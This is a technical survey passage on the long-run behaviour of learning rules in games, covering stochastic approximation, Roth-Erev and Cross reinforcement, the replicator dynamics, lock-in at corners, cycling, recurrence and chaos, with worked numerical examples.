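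In other cases, an internally chain transitive set can be much larger than the set of points to which the equation's solutions converge. Consider a point that moves round a circle at speed 1 − cos θ, where θ is its angle. Every solution converges to the only rest point, θ = 0. Yet the whole circle is internally chain transitive, because a tiny jump past the rest point begins another lap. Adding 1/t to the speed makes the point pass θ = 0 again and again, and it never comes to rest, though each lap takes longer than the last. This is why Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, warn that convergence of all the equation's solutions does not necessarily imply convergence of the random process.

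Such laps can be ruled out with a Lyapunov function, which is a function of the state that rises along every solution except at rest points, or falls along every one. If the function's values at the rest points do not fill an interval, tiny jumps cannot undo this rise or fall. A chain that starts away from a rest point then cannot return to where it began, so the limit set consists only of rest points. The circle has no Lyapunov function, because the function would have to rise or fall all the way round and still return to its original value.

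Many games do have such a function. Leslie shows that in a partnership game, where all players receive the same payoff, the expected payoff rises along the replicator dynamics. Its rate of increase is the sum, over the players, of the variance of the payoffs to each player's possible actions. *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms* (Bournez and Cohen, 2009) uses the expected value of the potential in the same way for potential games. In the running game, this is the expected number of defectors, which rises until both players' probabilities are at 0 or 1.

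Leslie tested the method in a partnership game that pays both players 1 if they match on the first action, 0.5 if they match on the second, and 0 otherwise. Under the equation, about 26.4% of starting points lead to the worse match. In 1,000 simulated runs of Cross's rule with ρ = 0.8 and random starting points, 287 ended there and 713 at the better match. Chance could account for a difference of that size, so the equation gives a good estimate of how often these learners settle on an average payoff of 0.5 rather than 1.

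### Rules that jump

The equation for Cross's rule has a single expected motion at every state, but fictitious play does not. Its state is the frequency with which each player has chosen each action. Because these frequencies are averages, they follow the common form, in which the new frequency is the old one plus 1/(n + 1) times the difference between the latest action and the old frequency. The latest action is a best response, so the motion is towards a best response. The best response can switch abruptly when the opponent's frequencies cross a threshold, and at the threshold every mixture of the two actions is a best response.

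*Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2005) extends the theorem, with the same conclusion, to equations that allow a set of motions at each state. The set must be non-empty, closed, bounded and convex, must not grow too fast with the distance from the origin, and must include the limits of the motions at nearby states. Solutions then exist from every starting point, but there may be more than one. For example, if the speed is 1 to the right of 0 and can be anything between 0 and 1 at 0, a solution can rest at 0 for any length of time and then leave. Internally chain transitive sets are defined as before, except that each stretch of the chain can follow any of the solutions.

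The extension also covers a learner whose opponents follow no known rule. It allows for every motion that the opponents' choices could cause, and the theorem still limits where play can end up.

The equation tracks only the state, which for fictitious play is how often each player separately has chosen each action. It therefore cannot show that the fictitious-play pair who always chose the same action earned 0. Cross learners avoid this problem because they draw their actions independently given the state, so chance differences between actual and expected payoffs average out over the rounds.

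### Constant steps

Many practical learners keep a constant step size so they can keep reacting to a changing environment. Bournez and Cohen consider rules in which every player draws an action in each round and one randomly selected player then updates its probabilities with step size b. If each round counts as b units of time, the random path converges in distribution to the solution of the mean-field equation as b goes to 0.

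This result applies to any fixed stretch of that clock, so the equation describes a learner with constant step size b only while the number of rounds times b stays bounded. A stretch of length T contains T/b rounds, each adding noise with variance proportional to b², so the total variance is proportional to bT. With b = 0.001 and 10,000 rounds, bT is 0.01, and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation about a tenth of that of one round's noise before it is multiplied by b. After ten million rounds, bT is 10 and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

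Beyond that horizon, the learning process can end up far from the equation's solution. Leslie reports Börgers and Sarin's result that, with a fixed step size, each player converges to a pure strategy with probability 1. These strategies need not form a Nash equilibrium, and in matching pennies they cannot, because that game has no pure equilibrium.

Play in the running example can settle permanently on mutual cooperation. Suppose that both players start by cooperating with probability 0.5 and use Cross's rule with a step size of 1. If both cooperate in the first round, each cooperates with probability 0.875 in the second, and if both do so again, with probability 0.969 in the third. The chance of a defection falls so fast that there is a probability of about 0.176 that neither player ever defects, in which case each averages 3. Some other runs settle on mutual cooperation after early defections,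 and the rest end in mutual defection. The expected long-run average is therefore at least 1.35, whereas the equation predicts 1. The probability that neither player ever defects is about 0.039 with a step size of 0.5 and about one in six million with a step size of 0.1.

With a constant step size, a learning rule can behave differently from its differential equation even without noise. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, compare three discrete-time models that all have the replicator dynamics as their continuous-time limit: a biological one, imitation between pairs of players, and exponential learning. The models can behave in drastically different ways, from convergence to chaos, even in symmetric games with two players and two actions. The equation leaves out terms proportional to the square of the step size, which differ between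 the models.

Physicists often remove the noise differently, by letting the players meet infinitely often between adjustments, so that each adjustment responds to an exact average payoff. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, extend this approach to games in which the players' actions also change their environment. They report from earlier work that a finite number of meetings can change the long-run behaviour markedly, for instance by producing oscillations that the noiseless version lacks.

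### Corners that hold a learner

Hopkins and Posch use a simple game to show that lock-in can happen with shrinking steps too. Each of two players chooses U or D, and receives 2 from U and 1 from D whatever the other does. If x and y are the probabilities of U, the replicator dynamics are dx/dt = x(1 − x) and dy/dt = y(1 − y), and every path that starts inside the square goes to the corner where both choose U.

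The corner attracts only the interior of the square. A player who starts with x = 0 stays at 0 forever, so the corner is not a global attractor. This rules out using the classic theorem that a random process with steps of order 1/n converges with probability 1 to the equation's global attractor, if it has one.

This gap matters under Brian Arthur's version of accumulated reinforcement. A player chooses each action with probability proportional to its running total, and rescales all the totals each round so that they sum to Cn after n rounds, for some constant C. The step size is then about 1/(Cn). In the game with U and D, if C is below 1, play converges with positive probability to one of the corners where at least one player always chooses D.

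The reason is that the probability of U shrinks too fast while the player keeps choosing D. After n rounds of D in a row, it is roughly proportional to n^(−1/C). With C = 1/2 this is 1/n², which has a finite sum over all rounds, so the player may well never try U again. With C = 2 it falls only as 1/√n, the sum is infinite, and the player is certain to return to U. Hopkins and Posch cite Martin Posch's earlier result that in any game with two players and two actions, Arthur's rule cannot converge to an unstable rest point if C exceeds every payoff.

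The same test applies to Cross's rule in the running game. During a long run of mutual cooperation, each player receives a rescaled payoff of 0.75. With steps of 1/(n + 100), the probability of defecting falls like n^−0.75, which has an infinite sum, so defections keep occurring. The equation's drift then carries play away from the corner, and both players end up averaging 1. With ρ = 0.8, the probability of defecting falls faster than any power of n. There is then a positive probability that the players cooperate for ever and average 3, although from an even start this probability is far too small for the outcome to appear in any simulation. Both schedules satisfy every condition of the limit-set theorem and lead to the same equation.

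Robin Pemantle proved that a stochastic approximation converges to an unstable rest point with probability zero, provided that noise keeps pushing the process away from that point. Near a corner this noise fades, because a player who almost always chooses the same action almost never sees an unexpected outcome. In Leslie's simulations, Cross learners with shrinking steps did converge to pure outcomes that were not Nash equilibria.

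Several researchers overlooked these conditions. Hopkins and Posch found that Aldo Rustichini had relied on the global-attractor theorem, and that Arthur and, separately, Jean-François Laslier and colleagues had relied on Pemantle's result, in settings where those results do not apply. Their conclusions were essentially correct, but their proofs were invalid. Bournez and Cohen point out that a published convergence theorem for a similar algorithm is false, because play may converge to unstable points that are not Nash equilibria. Whether a learner can get stuck at such a corner therefore has to be determined separately for each rule. Hopkins and Posch prove that a learner using the accumulated reinforcement rule of Alvin Roth and Ido Erev cannot.

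## Where learners who reinforce by accumulated payoff end up

Whether a learner can get stuck at a corner depends on how fast the probabilities of the unused actions shrink. In Alvin Roth and Ido Erev's accumulated reinforcement rule, the player's own earnings determine that speed. In *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (1995), Roth and Erev tried to explain how people behaved in experiments on three games with similar equilibria. People approached the equilibrium as they gained experience in only two of the games. Models of this kind tracked the observed behaviour well over the number of rounds that people actually played. Other fields have since adopted the rule. For example, *The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to model how speakers come to prefer one way of expressing a message.

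### How earnings set the step size

Each player keeps a positive number, called a propensity, for each action. The player chooses an action with probability equal to its propensity divided by the sum of the player's propensities. After each round, the player adds the payoff to the propensity of the action it chose and leaves the others unchanged. Payoffs have to be positive, since otherwise a propensity could fall below zero.

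If a player's propensities sum to Q, a payoff of u moves the probability of the chosen action towards 1 by the fraction u/(Q + u) of the remaining distance. Under Cross's rule this fraction depends only on the payoff, but here it also shrinks as Q grows.

Q is the starting total plus everything the player has earned, so after a large number of rounds n, Q/n is close to the player's average payoff. The step size is 1/Q, or roughly 1/(n × average payoff). After the same number of rounds, a player who has averaged 4 takes steps about half as large as a player who has averaged 2.

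Hopkins and Posch turn this into a mean-field equation. The expected change in the probability xⱼ of action j is xⱼ(uⱼ − ū)/Q, apart from terms of order 1/Q², in the notation used earlier for Cross's rule. If μ stands for n/Q and the clock advances by 1/n in round n, the equations are

dxⱼ/dt = μxⱼ(uⱼ − ū) and dμ/dt = μ(1 − μū).

The second equation pulls μ towards 1/ū. Putting that value into the first gives

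dxⱼ/dt = xⱼ(uⱼ − ū)/ū,

the adjusted replicator dynamics, also named after the biologist John Maynard Smith. It has the same rest points as the standard version. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by 10 does not affect it, but adding 10 to them slows it down, because the differences between actions then matter less relative to the average.

### How fast a worse action disappears

In the earlier game, where U pays 2 and D pays 1 whatever the opponent does, a player with propensities of 50 and 50 chooses U with probability 0.5. If the player chooses U, the probability of U rises to 52/102, and if the player chooses D, it falls to 50/101. The average of the two is 0.5024, so the expected change is about 0.0024. The formula gives 0.5 × (2 − 1.5)/100 = 0.0025.

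Suppose that each propensity grows by exactly its expected amount. Each round, U's propensity then grows by the fraction 2/Q and D's by the fraction 1/Q, so U's stays proportional to the square of D's. Eventually almost every round adds 2 to U's propensity, so after n rounds it is about 2n, and D's propensity grows like √n. Each choice of D adds 1 to D's propensity, so the number of times the player chooses D also grows like √n. The average payoff is 2 minus the share of rounds with D, so it approaches 2 with a shortfall of order 1/√n.

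With starting propensities of 1 and 1, this calculation predicts 139 choices of D in the first 10,000 rounds, for an average payoff of 1.986. In the first million rounds it predicts 1,412, for an average of 1.9986.

*A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, by Robin Pemantle, gives a short proof that the square-root law is exact up to a random factor. Give each action an alarm clock that rings at a rate equal to its propensity, and add the action's payoff to its propensity whenever it rings. The next alarm to ring is U's with probability equal to U's share of the total propensity, so the order of the rings follows the learning rule. The two clocks run independently, and by time t U's propensity has grown to roughly e²ᵗ and D's to roughly eᵗ, each multiplied by a random factor that depends mainly on the first few rings. With starting propensities of 1 and 1, only half of all runs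 have between roughly 55 and 400 choices of D in the first 10,000 rounds.

For other payoffs, the number of times the player chooses the worse action in n rounds grows like n raised to the ratio of the lower payoff to the higher. If D paid 1.9 instead of 1, the exponent would be 0.95, and it would take about a million times as many rounds to halve the share of D. Statisticians worked this out for clinical trials that assign more patients to whichever treatment has done better so far. *Asymptotic properties of a multicolored random reinforced urn model* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to several options and several draws at a time.

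The shrinking step size also makes an experienced learner very slow to adapt. Suppose the player has propensities of 20,000 for U and 141 for D after 10,000 rounds, and the two actions' payoffs are then swapped. At the expected growth rates, D's propensity would take about four million more rounds to catch up with U's. *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size* (2017) notes that this rule avoids convergence to outcomes that are not Nash equilibria, but describes the shrinking step as a serious limit on its use.

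### Why the wrong corner cannot hold the learner

The square-root calculation assumes that the player goes on choosing U often enough for averages to make sense. Ruling out a permanent lock-in to D requires a separate proof, because Pemantle's theorem does not cover pure outcomes. Hopkins and Posch's proof for the general case becomes quite simple in the game with U and D.

Suppose the player starts with a propensity of q₀ for U and a total propensity of Q₀, and then chooses D every time. After n rounds the probability of U is q₀/(Q₀ + n). These probabilities sum to infinity, so the player will eventually choose U with probability 1.

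Now let q be the current propensity of U and x its probability, and consider 1/x. Its expected change in one round is

(1 − x)(2 − q)/(q(q + 2)).

Once the player has chosen U, q is above 2, and from then on 1/x falls on average in every round. A quantity that is never negative and never rises on average converges to a finite number with probability 1. If x went to 0, 1/x would grow without bound, so x goes to 0 with probability 0.

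In the general version, some player has an unused action that would pay at least d more than the player's current average, and no payoff exceeds M. The argument starts once that action's propensity exceeds M²/d. If all propensities start positive, play therefore has probability zero of converging to any outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium.

Hopkins and Posch also exclude Nash equilibria that are linearly unstable under the adjusted dynamics, meaning that a small displacement in some direction grows exponentially. In a game where both players get 4 if their actions match and 2 if they do not, tossing fair coins is an equilibrium in which each averages 3, but any slight lean towards one action makes that action more attractive to the other player. Pemantle's theorem requires noise in every direction, whereas a 1998 theorem by Brandière requires it only in the unstable directions. These directions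 involve only actions that the players still use, so the noise is there. In the example game, the two learners end up matching and average 4 each.

The first step of the proof does not hold for Arthur's variant, because rescaling the totals to Cn shrinks U's propensity while the player keeps choosing D. Posch (1994), in *Cycling with a Generalized Urn Scheme and a Learning Algorithm*, conjectured that Arthur's rule with C = 1 always reaches a strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player would lose by changing its action alone, if there is one. The later result that learners with C below 1 can lock in to D refutes this, because only the ratio of payoffs to C matters. Payoffs of 4 and 2 with C = 1 have the same effect as payoffs of 2 and 1 with C = 1/2.

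### The running prisoner's dilemma

The Roth-Erev rule needs positive payoffs, and the running game has a payoff of 0. Adding 1 to every payoff gives 5, 4, 2 and 1. Beggs (2005), in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning*, proves that if all players use the rule, it eliminates iteratively dominated strategies. These are the actions removed by repeatedly discarding any action that does worse than some alternative against all of the other players' remaining actions. Cooperation is eliminated in the first round, so both players' probability of cooperating tends to 0 with probability 1, and each player's average payoff tends to 2, or 1 in the original units.

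Near mutual defection, defecting yields 2 and cooperating yields 1, as with U and D, so each player's number of cooperative choices again grows like √n. In this game the slow decline in cooperation helps the players, because the mean of their two average payoffs, in original units, is 1 plus the sum of their shares of cooperation. That mean therefore approaches 1 from above.

The constant added to payoffs does not change the limit, but it strongly affects how quickly play approaches it. Suppose both players start with propensities of 50 and 50. The mean-field equation predicts that each player's average payoff over the first million rounds, in original units, is 1.05 if 1 is added to every payoff and 1.54 if 9 is added. With 9 added, each player still cooperates about a quarter of the time after those million rounds. The learning rule does not specify which constant to use.

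Arthur's variant can lock in to mutual cooperation. While both players cooperate, each receives 4 in the raised units, and the probability of defecting falls like n^(−4/C). If C is below 4, these probabilities have a finite sum over all rounds, so with positive probability neither player ever defects. With C = 2 and starting propensities of 1 and 1, that probability is about 0.088. If neither player ever defects, each averages 3 in original units. Under the Roth-Erev rule, the probability of defecting during a run of cooperation falls only like 1/n, so both players are certain to defect eventually.

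### Constant-sum games

In a constant-sum game, the two players' payoffs add up to the same number in every cell. Adding 2 to every payoff in matching pennies gives a constant-sum game with positive payoffs, where the winner gets 3 and the loser 1. The value of a constant-sum game is the highest expected payoff that the first player can guarantee with a mixed strategy, which is 2 in this example.

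Beggs proves that when both players use the Roth-Erev rule in any two-player constant-sum game, their average payoffs converge to the value of the game. The proof that their choice probabilities also converge covers only games with a unique equilibrium that is either pure, or mixed with two actions per player. It therefore doesn't cover rock-paper-scissors, where the unique equilibrium mixes three actions, although the payoff result still applies.

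The role of the step size is easiest to see in matching pennies. Let x and y be the players' probabilities of heads, and let g = (2x − 1)(2y − 1), the first player's expected winnings before adding 2. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) is largest at the equilibrium and falls to 0 at the edge of the square. Under the standard replicator dynamics it never changes, so play circles the equilibrium forever. Under the adjusted dynamics it grows at the relative rate 4g²/(4 − g²), which is positive whenever g is not 0, so play spirals inwards. This happens because the losing player, who moves inwards, has the lower average payoff and so moves faster than the winning player, who moves outwards.

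Arthur's rule gives both players the same step size and so leads to the standard dynamics. Posch (1997), in *Cycling in a stochastic learning algorithm for normal form games*, proves that its learners cycle with positive probability in two-player games with two actions each and only a mixed equilibrium. The earlier working paper adds that the length of the cycles, counted in rounds, grows exponentially, so the average frequencies need not converge. In matching pennies, these learners' average payoffs also keep fluctuating. Whether the average payoffs of players with the same information converge to the value of the game can therefore depend on whether the players rescale their propensities.

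It is not known how far the convergence result extends beyond constant-sum games. Adding a constant to one player's payoffs whenever the opponent chooses heads leaves both players' best responses unchanged, but it changes that player's average payoff and therefore the adjusted dynamics. Hopkins and Posch at first expected Beggs's result to carry over to such games, but found that it does not do so in any simple way.

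### Games with several strict equilibria

Suppose two players each receive 3 if they match on A, 2 if they match on B and 1 if they do not match. Both matches are strict equilibria. Hopkins and Posch show that in partnership games such as this one, learners converge to a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1, apart from degenerate cases. Play can settle on either match, so each run has a long-run average payoff of 3 or 2, depending largely on chance in the early rounds.

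*Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement* (Ianni, 2012) examines how likely play is to stay near one of the matches once it has come close. Near a strict equilibrium, solutions of the replicator dynamics converge exponentially fast, which continually corrects the errors that noise introduces. If play is close to the equilibrium at round n₀, the probability that it ever strays more than ε from the replicator solution is at most a constant times 1/(ε²n₀). The abstract states that such play reaches the equilibrium with probability one, but the theorem shows only that this probability approaches one as n₀ grows. Two players who are close to matching on B after 100 rounds can still move away from it, but after a million rounds this is very unlikely. Under Cross's rule with a constant step size, having played more rounds does not in itself make moving away less likely.

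Whether chance can leave learners with a poor outcome depends on the game. Hu and colleagues report a 2009 proof by Argiento and colleagues that, in the signalling game with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, Roth-Erev learners always come to use a different signal for each state. Their average payoff therefore tends to 1, the maximum. With three states they may do worse, as described earlier.

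### Adding the payoffs of actions not taken

The rule uses only the payoff that the player received. If the player also observes the payoffs that the other actions would have given, it can add them to those actions' propensities. In the game with U and D, doing so lowers the player's long-run average payoff. The propensity of U then grows by 2 and that of D by 1 in every round, so the probability of U tends to 2/3 and the average payoff tends to 5/3. The average payoff of a player who ignores the forgone payoffs tends to 2.

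*Reinforcement Learning with Foregone Payoff Information in Normal Form Games* (Funai, 2019) proves that in many games, learners who also count forgone payoffs converge with probability 1 to a point where each player chooses every action in proportion to its expected payoff. This is a Nash equilibrium only if every player chooses all its actions equally often. In a game that pays both players 2 if they match and 1 if they do not, these learners end up choosing each of their two actions half the time and average 1.5. Players who use the original rule, which counts only received payoffs, learn to match and average 2. The result still holds if players give forgone payoffs less weight than received ones, as long as the weight is above about 0.65.

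In the running game with 1 added to every payoff, Funai's condition for convergence holds. If both players cooperate with probability p, cooperating yields 1 + 3p on average and defecting yields 2 + 3p. The limit must satisfy p = (1 + 3p)/(3 + 6p), which gives p² = 1/6 and p ≈ 0.41. Each player then averages about 1.82 in original units, compared with 1 under the original rule, because neither player learns to defect all the time. This limit depends on the constant added, unlike that of the original rule. With 9 added, p is about 0.48 and the average is 1.95.

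Players can also keep every action in use by experimenting, which means adding a little to the propensities of unchosen actions regardless of the payoffs they would have given. Hopkins (2002), in *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games*, finds that the expected motion of reinforcement learning with experimentation is a perturbed form of the replicator dynamics. The same is true of stochastic fictitious play, in which players respond, with some randomness, to how often the opponent has played each action. The two rules will therefore have the same long-run behaviour in many cases, even though they use quite different information.

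## The kinds of long-run behaviour: rest points, cycles, recurrence and chaos

Learning rules with the same mean-field equation tend to behave alike in the long run, so classifying the behaviour of these equations covers many rules at once. A solution can converge to a rest point, cycle, or keep moving within a bounded region without doing either.

### Names for where play goes

A rest point is a state that does not change under the dynamics. It is stable if every path that starts close enough to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if all such paths also converge to it. In the running prisoner's dilemma, the replicator dynamics have four rest points, the corners of the square of cooperation probabilities. Two players who cooperate with probability exactly 1 always will, but if both start at 0.999, play drifts to mutual defection, the only asymptotically stable corner.

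A closed orbit is a path that returns to its starting state after a fixed time and then repeats. It is a limit cycle if some other path approaches it in the long run. A system has Poincaré recurrence if almost every path comes back arbitrarily close to its starting state infinitely often, though it may never return to that state exactly. "Almost every" means that the starting states of any exceptions have zero total volume.

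Mathematicians define chaos in several ways, but the usual numerical test is whether paths that start very close together separate at an exponential rate on average while staying in a bounded region. This rate is called the Lyapunov exponent. If it is positive, a tiny error in the estimate of the current state grows so quickly that long-range prediction becomes impossible.

An attractor is a closed set that all paths starting in some surrounding region approach uniformly. It contains only states that these paths keep coming close to. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, also require that it contain no smaller attractor.

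A state is chain recurrent if the kind of chain used in the limit-set theorem, made of long stretches of solutions with tiny jumps between them, can lead from it back to itself. Two chain-recurrent states belong to the same chain component if such chains lead from each to the other. Each internally chain transitive set lies inside a single chain component. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) builds on a theorem Charles Conley published in 1978, which says that any such system has a function that is constant on each chain component and falls along every path outside the components. Every path therefore approaches one of the components.

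The replicator dynamics give very different results in the two games used so far.

| | Running prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Rest points | The four corners | The four corners and the centre |
| Asymptotically stable points | Mutual defection | None |
| Closed orbits | None | One through every other interior point |
| Smallest attractor | Mutual defection | The whole square |
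| Chain components | Each corner by itself | The whole square |

In matching pennies, tiny jumps can move play from one closed orbit to another, so the whole square is one component, although the only Nash equilibrium is at its centre. None of these orbits is a limit cycle, because nearby paths follow closed orbits of their own.

Some of this holds well beyond the replicator dynamics. In follow-the-regularized-leader, a player adds up what each action would have earned so far and chooses the mixed strategy that maximizes the expected total minus a penalty for concentrating on few actions. Exponential learning uses an entropy-based penalty. With a squared penalty, a player can drop an action altogether. In the running game, a player who starts by cooperating half the time stops completely after one unit of time with the squared penalty, while under the replicator dynamics the probability of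 cooperating never reaches 0.

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove for this family that if a path starting inside the strategy space converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, recall that a point is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium, so a mixed equilibrium is never asymptotically stable.

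### Three meanings of convergence

When researchers report that learning converges, they may mean that the players' current probabilities converge, that each player's time-averaged probabilities converge, or that the joint frequencies of the players' actions converge. If current probabilities converge and the players draw their actions independently, the joint frequencies converge too. If the joint frequencies converge, so do each player's action frequencies and average payoff. None of these implications holds in reverse.

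In the earlier example, two agents alternated between matching and mismatching their actions in ever longer blocks. Each agent's action frequencies converged, but the frequencies of their joint actions did not. Their average payoffs still converged in the running game, but would oscillate forever in a game that pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Average play can converge to equilibrium while players do much worse than in equilibrium. In one example, many drivers choose between two roads every day, and the travel time on each road equals the share of drivers on it. All of them use exponential learning with step size η and start with the same probabilities. If p is the share on the first road, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) changes by −η(2p − 1) each day. With η below 4, the share converges to one half and everyone's travel time is 0.5. With η = 8, the share ends up alternating between about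 0.979 and 0.021, because nearly all drivers switch each day to the road that was less crowded the day before. Each road's average share is still one half, as in equilibrium, but the average travel time is about 0.96.

### Games with a potential

In a potential game, the expected potential rises along the replicator dynamics except at rest points, so every limit point is a rest point.

Abbadi and colleagues extend part of this result to weakly acyclic games. In these games, players can reach a pure Nash equilibrium from any combination of actions by switching one at a time, with no switch lowering the switching player's payoff. If no player is ever indifferent between two combinations that differ only in its own action, the minimal attractors are exactly the strict equilibria. Abbadi and colleagues also cite a result by Tom Johnston and others that nearly all random games with a pure equilibrium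 are weakly acyclic when there are many players with few actions each. Paths in weakly acyclic games are still not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, because they can also approach sets that are not attractors.

The drivers' game has a potential as well, so the guarantee depends on small steps. Large ones can overshoot the equilibrium every day.

### Zero-sum games

As noted earlier, play in matching pennies circles the equilibrium under the replicator dynamics. To prove this, let x and y be the two players' probabilities of heads. The first player's payoff from heads exceeds that from tails by 2(2y − 1), and for the second player the difference is −2(2x − 1). The replicator dynamics are therefore

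dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

The logarithm of x(1 − x) changes at the rate (1 − 2x)/(x(1 − x)) × dx/dt, which is −2(2x − 1)(2y − 1). The logarithm of y(1 − y) changes at the rate 2(2x − 1)(2y − 1). The two rates cancel, so the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) is constant.

The curves on which this product is constant are closed loops around the centre, with no rest points on them, so play cycles forever. If play starts at x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, each player's probability of heads keeps swinging between 0.2 and 0.8.

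A similar quantity exists in every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, where both players use all their actions. If the equilibrium probabilities are pᵢ and qⱼ, the quantity is the sum of all pᵢ ln xᵢ and qⱼ ln yⱼ. Its rate of change is the payoff of p against the second player's current strategy minus the payoff of the first player's current strategy against q. Both payoffs equal the value of the game, so the quantity stays constant. The path therefore cannot approach the edge of the strategy space, where the quantity falls to minus infinity.

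Recurrence also requires that the flow preserve volume. It does if we describe each player by the differences between its actions' running payoff totals, because these differences change at a rate that depends only on the opponent's strategy. Poincaré's recurrence theorem then applies to almost every path. In 2018, Panayotis Mertikopoulos, Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras proved recurrence for follow-the-regularized-leader in general.

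The time averages do converge. In matching pennies, ln(x/(1 − x)) stays bounded and changes at the rate 2(2y − 1), so the time average of 2y − 1 must go to zero. The same argument with the players exchanged shows that the time average of 2x − 1 also goes to zero.

With discrete steps of constant size, exponential learners spiral outwards instead. In the coordinates ln(x/(1 − x)) and ln(y/(1 − y)), the quantity −ln[x(1 − x)y(1 − y)] is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at the equilibrium. The replicator dynamics follow a level curve of the bowl, but a discrete step moves along the tangent to the curve, so it always ends higher up. Near the equilibrium, each round with step size η multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + η²). With a step size of 0.1, a lap takes about 63 rounds and ends about 37% further out. With 0.01, it takes about 628 rounds and ends about 3% further out.

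James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2018 that such learners move towards the edge in zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues cite this as a case where guarantees about time averages still hold although play diverges. In matching pennies with step size η, each player's average probability of heads ends up within η/2 of one half.

### Chaos

When two players have two actions each, the state has two dimensions, and chaos is impossible under a differential equation because its paths cannot cross. With three actions each, the state has four dimensions, and chaos becomes possible even though paths still cannot cross.

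Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer showed in 2002 that the behaviour of two reinforcement learners playing rock-paper-scissors can be chaotic. A win is worth 1, a loss −1, and a tie an adjustable amount. In the zero-sum version, one player gains from a tie what the other loses. If ties are worth nothing, the motion is regular. Otherwise, some starting points lead to regular motion and others to chaos. The time averages of the strategies still converge to equal use of the three actions, because the argument for recurrence does not depend on whether the motion is regular.

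To find out whether such games are unusual, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated games at random. Two players had 50 moves each, so the state had 98 dimensions. The payoffs came from a normal distribution, with a correlation Γ between what the two players receive from the same pair of moves. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, and at Γ = 0 the payoffs are unrelated. In each step a player multiplied every move's running total by 1 − α, added the move's expected payoff, and chose moves with probabilities proportional to exp(β × total). Here β was 0.01 and α set how quickly players forgot past payoffs, with α = 0 corresponding to the replicator dynamics.

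Play settled when Γ was near −1 and memory was short. With long memory and payoffs closer to uncorrelated, it usually went into limit cycles or chaos. The most complicated chaos occurred with long memory and Γ near −0.6. In one case, the probability of a move fell as low as 10⁻⁷² between bursts in which the player was very likely to choose it. Total payoffs also fluctuated in bursts separated by quiet periods. Some runs followed a complicated path for a long time and then suddenly moved to a rest point, so even a long simulation can give a wrong picture of the long-run behaviour.

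Play in this model can settle down without reaching a Nash equilibrium. At a rest point, the log of the ratio of two moves' probabilities is β/α times the difference in their expected payoffs. Short memory therefore makes play converge partly by keeping it close to random. Galla and Farmer argue that parameter values estimated from experiments with people fall near or inside the chaotic region, but those experiments mostly used games with few moves.

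Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculate that when players have many possible moves, the range of parameters for which learning reaches a stable rest point shrinks to zero as the number of players grows. Cycles and chaos appear mainly in competitive games, while cooperative games tend to have many possible rest points.

Large steps can produce chaos in much simpler settings. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* considers two equally large groups of agents, one learning three times as fast as the other. When both learn slowly, the population settles at a fixed point. As both learning rates rise in the same proportion, the population's behaviour becomes unstable or chaotic.

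### Many players without chaos

The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem applies to smooth differential equations in two dimensions with finitely many rest points. Under these conditions, a bounded path can approach only a rest point, a closed orbit, or a set of rest points joined by connecting paths. The boundary of the square in matching pennies is an example of the last type, with four corners as rest points and edges that lead from each corner to the next.

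*Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2022) proves the same for certain games with any number of players. Each player must have two actions and a payoff that depends only on its own action and that of at most one other player. The network of influences must be connected, and the players must use follow-the-regularized-leader with a smooth penalty that keeps both actions in use. The payoffs can otherwise be anything.

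If the players form a ring, each one's running totals respond only to the player before it. John Mallet-Paret and Hal Smith had already proved that systems with this one-way pattern behave like two-dimensional ones, whatever their size. Players outside the ring respond to it but don't affect it.

Czechowski and Piliouras simulated a ring of four players, two of whom try to match the player before them while the other two try to mismatch. They found rest points and cycles but no chaos, and almost all paths went to one of two pure equilibria. If each player's payoff can depend on everyone's choices, three players with two actions each are enough for chaos. In an example by Telmo Peixe and Alexandre Rodrigues, chaos persists as one payoff parameter varies over much of the range from about 1.46 to 9.51.

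### Games in which no rule finds the equilibria

Learning rules other than the replicator dynamics can also fail to reach equilibrium. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that no uncoupled rule in the form of a smooth differential equation leads to the Nash equilibrium in every game that has exactly one. Under an uncoupled rule, players adjust without knowing each other's payoffs, so a player cannot tell whether everyone is content or only that player is.

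Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the restriction to uncoupled rules. Their players may know everything about the game. The rule only has to be deterministic and continuous, depend on the current mixed strategies, and stay put at every Nash equilibrium. Convergence means that some continuous function falls along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. The theorem is that some games have no such rule. The proof uses this game, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986:

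| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Centre | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

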